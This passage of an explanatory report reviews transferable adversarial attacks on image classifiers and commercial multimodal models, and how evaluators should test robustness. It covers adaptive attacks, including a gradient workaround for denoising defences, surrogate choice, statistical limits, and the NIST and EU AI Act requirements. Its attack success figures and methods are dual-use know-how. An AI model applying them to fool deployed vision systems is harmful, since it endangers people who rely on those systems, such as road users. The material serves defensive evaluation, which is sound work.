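| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

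The August results are the cleaner test, because the researchers had tuned the attack's settings on the first six models. The final attack averaged 85.5 per cent on the 100 pairs used for tuning, 75.0 per cent on all 1,000 pairs, and 66.7 per cent on the five models in the August test.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different attack on 24 models, with the same budget and nearly the same criterion. The attack's average success rate on ten recent commercial models was 77.1 per cent, ranging from 62.3 per cent on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7 per cent on Grok 4.3. Success rates on the other 14 models ranged from 49.2 per cent on Seed 2.0 to 95.5 per cent on LLaVA v1.6.

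The attack's average success rate on six of the commercial models fell from 81.4 per cent at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 47.7 per cent at 8/255. At 8/255, it worked 59 per cent of the time on Qwen 3.5 but only 25 per cent on Kimi K2.5.

Other results are harder to compare. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports a best-case success rate of 93 per cent on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for attacks made without querying the target. The best case for a version that does query the target is 97 per cent, but that isn't transfer in the strict sense. The attack in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) succeeded at most about 20 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini at a budget of 16/255.

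Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models resisted attacks better than GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models, though its attack changes the text as well as the image.

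Attacks can also become outdated. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack reports over 90 per cent success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Nie and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-5.4, it succeeded 29.1 per cent of the time. The two figures may rest on different criteria, but a success rate measured on one generation of models is a poor predictor of the rate on the next.

The newest models tested by Jia and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy are the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. None of the three studies gives an attack success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model, so the vulnerability of the current generation is an open question.

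### What counts as success against a multimodal model

A similarity score of 0.5 means roughly that the two descriptions share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results at a threshold of 0.9, where its best attack succeeded on only 3.3 per cent of images for GPT-5.2, 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 12.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. That threshold may be too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture can emphasise different things. Scoring pairs of descriptions of the same unaltered photograph would show how strict it is.

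Unrelated pictures rarely pass the lower threshold. In the main test by Jia and colleagues, two older attacks, COA and AnyAttack, scored below 1 per cent on all six commercial models, with the same perturbation budget (16/255) and the same judge as the newer attacks. A change of that size therefore doesn't by itself make a model describe the target, so the newer attacks' high rates must come from what their perturbations contain.

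The perturbations may contain a faint picture of the target. When Nie and colleagues amplified theirs, they saw outlines and shapes related to the target photograph. The altered images still look like the source overall, so they are probably real adversarial examples, but they need the same blind check by people as the overturned buses. If some viewers notice the faint picture, a model that mentions it is not entirely wrong.

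Nie and colleagues also asked six commercial models questions about the source photographs, a test that doesn't depend on similarity scores. The attack lowered average accuracy from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent. The altered pictures therefore mislead the models on more than one kind of request. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rose from 64 per cent with no reasoning to 70 per cent with high reasoning effort.

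Ordinary image processing gives only limited protection. In tests by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models and 100 pairs, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 per cent, and DISCO, a program trained to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7 per cent. The attack wasn't designed to defeat these defences, so an attack adapted to them might do better.

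### How broad the families are

The multimodal results are the best evidence that a family of adversarial examples shared across models extends to commercial products. The attacks are targeted, they work on models from several companies, and damage to the image can't explain their success. But the companies keep their image encoders secret, so outsiders can't tell how much this success depends on those encoders resembling public ones.

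The five rates from August 2026 range from 55.7 to 81.2 per cent, so every model in that test shared the weakness to a considerable degree. A high average alone can hide products that an attack never fools.

Jia and colleagues used the same 1,000 pairs throughout, so their main results set a minimum for how many pairs fooled some combinations of models, although the rates don't directly show whether the same pictures fooled every model. The attack failed on 17.8 per cent of pairs for Claude Opus 4.8, 21.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 22.4 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even if no pair failed on more than one of these models, at least 38.7 per cent fooled all three. For all six models, the failure rates add up to more than 100 per cent, so the published averages don't prove that any single picture fooled every model.

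The tests on cars support a family of attacks that works across conditions, but on only one car. Two sticker designs, optimised to survive changes in distance and angle, hid a stop sign from that car throughout its approach in all three runs. The same designs failed on the other car that could read stop signs, which counts strongly against a family that works across models. The average success rate of 6.67 per cent describes neither car well, because each attack either always worked or never worked on a given car and sign.

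The 2022 cloud results are only weak evidence for a family of adversarial examples that transfers across models, because selected random noise did better than the average designed attack. The researchers also uploaded files directly, so the results don't show how a service would respond to a printed picture. The multimodal tests don't show this either. Jia and colleagues varied brightness and colour while computing their attack, but photographing a printout would change the image much more.

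## What an evaluator may conclude from one attack

The researchers who tested cars and commercial models prepared their attacks in bulk. A company checking its own product may start with much less, such as one altered picture that a customer has sent in. Suppose model A labels the altered stop sign x + δ as a speed-limit sign. The company could add that file to a list of blocked inputs, or it could repair the model. The argument that blocking the file isn't enough has four steps:

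1. The picture is an adversarial example for A.
2. It belongs to a larger set of adversarial inputs, either a region around the picture or a group that some rule describes.
3. That set extends to other images, models or conditions.
4. Blocking the one picture therefore leaves the weakness in place.

Step 1 is the easiest to check. The tester runs A on the picture again and asks people who haven't seen the original what the picture shows. The attack must also fit the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attack outside the threat model doesn't break a defence, because the defence's designers never claimed it would stop such an attack. If a company claims that A resists changes of up to 8/255, a printed sticker that fools A doesn't refute the claim, though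 it may show that the claim leaves out a serious threat.

The weakest form of step 2 is nearly always true. Changing one pixel value of x + δ by 1 produces a different file, and Tabacof and Valle's images usually stayed adversarial under far more noise than that. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore enough to show that a list of blocked files won't work.

Step 3 needs its own test because it can be false, as Nakkiran's attacks on a single network showed. Whether it is true matters once the company considers a larger repair, such as retraining A on variations of this one picture.

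### A test for each sense of "family"

| Sense | What the tester changes | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Around one image | The strength of δ, noise added to it, and new searches at right angles to it | The same noise on the unaltered picture |
| Across images | The picture: δ goes unchanged onto several hundred others that A reads correctly | The reversed pattern −δ, and random noise of the same size |
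| Across models | The model: others that played no part in computing δ receive the same file | Their answers on the clean picture and on a noisy one |
| Across conditions | The distance, angle, light and camera, after printing the picture | An unaltered print photographed in the same way |
| Across attack types | The attack: the tester trains A against the first type, then searches for attacks of another type | A without that training, and A trained against the second type |

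In the across-models test, one file gives a single yes or no for each model. If model B also misreads the stop sign, the tester knows that this file transfers to B, but not how often other files made by the same method would. To find that out, the tester has to run new attacks on new photographs and score them with one of the success measures used for transfer between models.

The evaluator should write down the rule describing the failures before collecting the cases that test it. After seeing ten failures, almost anyone can find a description that fits them, such as "stop signs at dusk with a bus behind them". The description is useful only if it also predicts failures among new pictures.

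The company can test step 4 directly by repairing the model and attacking it again. If a new search of the same kind succeeds about as often as before, the repair removed some examples but left the family in place. For example, a network trained on ten of the first universal perturbations was still easy to fool with a new one.

### Why a failed attack proves less

A failed attack may mean only that the search was poor. Failed transfer attacks are especially weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may have different weaknesses from the target. The network that Sitawarin and colleagues defended resisted most transfer attacks but failed on every image under a white-box attack.

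Carlini and colleagues state that a model resisting every white-box attacker also resists every black-box one, but that the reverse does not hold. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more. An attacker who can query the target may also be able to use a failed transfer. Suya and colleagues' review of black-box attacks describes hybrid methods that start from the transferred picture and improve it using the target's outputs.

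Transfer attacks are still useful for detecting when a defence hides its gradients. For this check, Carlini and colleagues advise using a surrogate as close to the target as possible, ideally the same network without its defence. They also suggest using an adversarially trained surrogate, attacking several surrogates at once, and choosing examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

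They list further signs that a failed attack was badly run:

- **A larger budget doesn't help.** Allowing bigger changes should never lower the success rate, and with no limit at all every attack should eventually succeed.
- **The model beats guessing when it can't.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than chance.
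- **More steps still help.** If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack stopped too soon. An attacker who can compute 100 steps can usually compute 1,000.
- **Random search wins.** If random changes fool the model on pictures where the main attack failed, the main attack needs work.

A mathematical proof can rule out attacks that a search might miss, but Carlini and colleagues note that it typically covers only a specific set of pictures. It shows that no change within the budget fools the model on any of those pictures, and it doesn't extend to new ones.

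### Attacks designed for the defence

Even a well-run white-box attack can fail because it was designed for a different kind of model. Evaluators are therefore advised to use adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the evaluation has to start again with a new attack. The paper compares this final attack to the test data that researchers hold back until a model is finished.

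Suppose the company puts a noise-removing program in front of A. The program may have no usable gradient, so projected gradient descent can't see through it and fails. An adaptive attacker knows that the program's output looks much like its input. The attacker runs the picture x′ through the program to get z, computes the gradient of A's loss at z, and uses it as if it were the gradient at x′:

gradient at x′ ≈ ∇_z L(θ, z, y), where z = denoise(x′).

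If the program also adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs. Both steps only help the search reach a weakness that A already had.

The guidance assumes that attackers know the defence, following a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a random number drawn afresh for each picture, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the model's answers. The defence's design doesn't count as such a secret. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that attackers can practise on a public defence of the same kind if one exists, so a tester should too.

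Adaptive testing is also easy to do badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried their own adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so passing a standard set of attacks isn't enough to show that a defence works. The paper leaves open whether some of the ideas behind the defences may help, but only a strong adaptive test could show it.

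The way a tester combines the results of several attacks also affects the reported accuracy. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the pictures. Reporting the worse result gives 50 per cent accuracy, but if the attacks succeed on different halves, an attacker who tries both fools the model every time. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting what amounts to union accuracy, the share of pictures the model classifies correctly under every attack.

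### Choosing surrogates by similarity

A white-box test doesn't measure how often an outsider without access to the model would succeed. That rate depends on the surrogate the outsider picks, and nobody can test every possible one. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, conclude that full coverage is infeasible and propose testing a small, deliberately varied set of surrogates instead.

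Full coverage would require finding every overlap between the target's adversarial subspaces and those of all possible surrogates, which no known method can do. This practical argument is convincing. Cox and Bunzel also cite a proof that a problem about fitting a classifier to data with outliers is NP-complete, meaning no fast general solution is known. The proof adds little to the argument because that problem concerns contaminated data rather than altered test images.

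They choose surrogates by centred kernel alignment, the similarity score that Klause and Bunzel had tried to use to predict transfer. To compute it, the tester shows the same n images to both networks and records one layer's activations in each. Let K be the n × n table of inner products between the first network's activations for every pair of images, and L the same table for the second network. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

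CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖).

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is the cosine between the two tables, treated as lists of numbers, and ranges from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose each network's layer has only one unit, and the networks are compared on two photographs of buses and two of dogs. The first network's unit gives 1 for each bus and −1 for each dog. A second network's unit gives 1 for each bus, −1 for one dog and 0 for the other, and its score against the first is 0.82. A third network's unit responds to daylight instead. If one bus and one dog are in daylight, it gives 1 for those two photographs and −1 for the others, and its score against the first is 0.

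If M is the model under test, Cox and Bunzel sort possible surrogates S into two groups:

similar: CKA(S, M) ≥ r₁

dissimilar: CKA(S, M) ≤ r₂

They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for r₁ and 0.35 for r₂, to be adjusted by experiment. The tester should use at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. They hope the similar surrogates will find most of the attacks the target shares with its close relatives, and that the dissimilar ones will find some that the others miss. A regression then turns the measured success rates into an estimate of the risk.

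Cox and Bunzel report no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether a set chosen this way yields more attacks than the same number of surrogates picked at random. The dissimilar surrogates might yield new attacks or just fewer. The paper also doesn't specify the regression, so readers cannot check its risk estimates.

The thresholds may also leave many targets without a surrogate that qualifies for one of the groups. They come from scores for pairs of convolutional networks, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 with a median of about 0.45. Only the most similar pairs in that study scored above 0.55, and only the least similar scored below 0.35. The right values for vision transformers or CLIP encoders could be quite different.

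More seriously, the method assumes that similarity predicts transfer. Cox and Bunzel cite the earlier study as evidence, but Klause and Bunzel found no attack for which the similarity score consistently predicted transfer. A company testing its own model has the model's gradients, so it can directly compute their alignment with each surrogate's gradients, which is closer to the cause of transfer than the similarity score is.

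Varying how the surrogates were trained has better support. Sitawarin and colleagues found that training method mattered more than architecture when they chose source models for training a defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that two networks with the same architecture may share few attacks if only one has had adversarial training. A fair test of Cox and Bunzel's proposal would choose three equal-sized sets of surrogates, one by similarity, one by type of training and one at random, and compare how well each predicted the success of attacks from surrogates outside all three.

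### How much 300 failures prove

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from some distribution, such as random camera angles, and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 300 draws, the limit is 0.99 per cent. With 3,000, it is about 0.1 per cent.

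This limit applies only to the distribution the tester drew from. If the 300 angles were all within 30 degrees of upright, it does not cover overturned signs. It also limits only how often an accident of this kind will cause an error, so an attacker may still be able to cause one. At a failure rate of 0.99 per cent, an attacker who makes 300 random attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

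An attacker with gradients searches for failures rather than sampling at random. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search may find one quickly. Small adversarial pixel perturbations are an extreme case, since random noise almost never produces them.

The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, and attacks rarely are. Suppose the 300 tests consist of ten attacks on each of 30 photographs. If all ten attacks on a photograph always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. With partial agreement, a common approximation divides the number of tests by

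1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attacks on each photograph and ρ is the correlation between their results. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55, and the limit is about 5.3 per cent.

In the road-sign tests on commercial cars, all three runs of each combination gave the same result, so the 90 runs provided no more information about success rates than 30 would have. They may have provided even less, because the 30 combinations used only four cars.

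Running two nearly identical attacks adds less than running one of them and a quite different attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the basic iterative method, which is almost the same as projected gradient descent but doesn't start from a random point.

An evaluator can't estimate a failure rate from the original stop sign, because the attacker searched for an image that fools model A rather than drawing one at random. To estimate a rate, the evaluator has to apply the same perturbation, δ, to new images. If δ fools A on 240 of 300 randomly chosen road signs that A read correctly without it, the success rate on signs of that kind is probably between 75 and 85 per cent.

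### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

The main American reference on such attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It classifies attacks on AI systems and describes the available defences. It covers universal perturbations, physical attacks and transfer between models, so it includes several of the families a tester might look for.

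They say that defences must be tested against strong adaptive attacks, and that a good defence must also withstand unforeseen attacks. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They warn that testing before release can prevent many attacks but can't guarantee that none remain, so organisations may need other safeguards where the stakes are high.

One case shows why evaluators shouldn't test only sophisticated attacks. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without computing gradients.

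The document by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. It doesn't require testing whether an attack belongs to a family, and it sets no pass mark and no required number of surrogates, images or conditions. Its closest equivalent to the across-attack-types test is testing against unforeseen attacks, but it leaves the choice of attacks to the tester.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Article 15, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by the system's surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve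 and control for" such attacks.

A failure can fall under either paragraph, depending on its cause. Paragraph 4 seems to apply if a sign-reading system fails because a storm has tilted a sign, and paragraph 5 if someone tilted it on purpose. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. In it, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and a mismatch between its legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

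Article 15 doesn't require tests of families either. It doesn't mention transfer, surrogates or adaptive attacks, or set a number of attacks that a system must withstand. Paragraph 5 is about vulnerabilities rather than particular inputs, so a provider that blocked one adversarial file but left its system vulnerable to similar ones would have a weak case for having complied, though this is an inference from the wording. The Act leaves the methods of measurement open, and paragraph 2 directs the Commission to encourage the development of such methods and of benchmarks.

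These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as those in medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

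High-risk systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Union says it delayed the rules partly because the technical standards are late. A requirement to test for families could still appear in those standards or in the benchmarks under paragraph 2.
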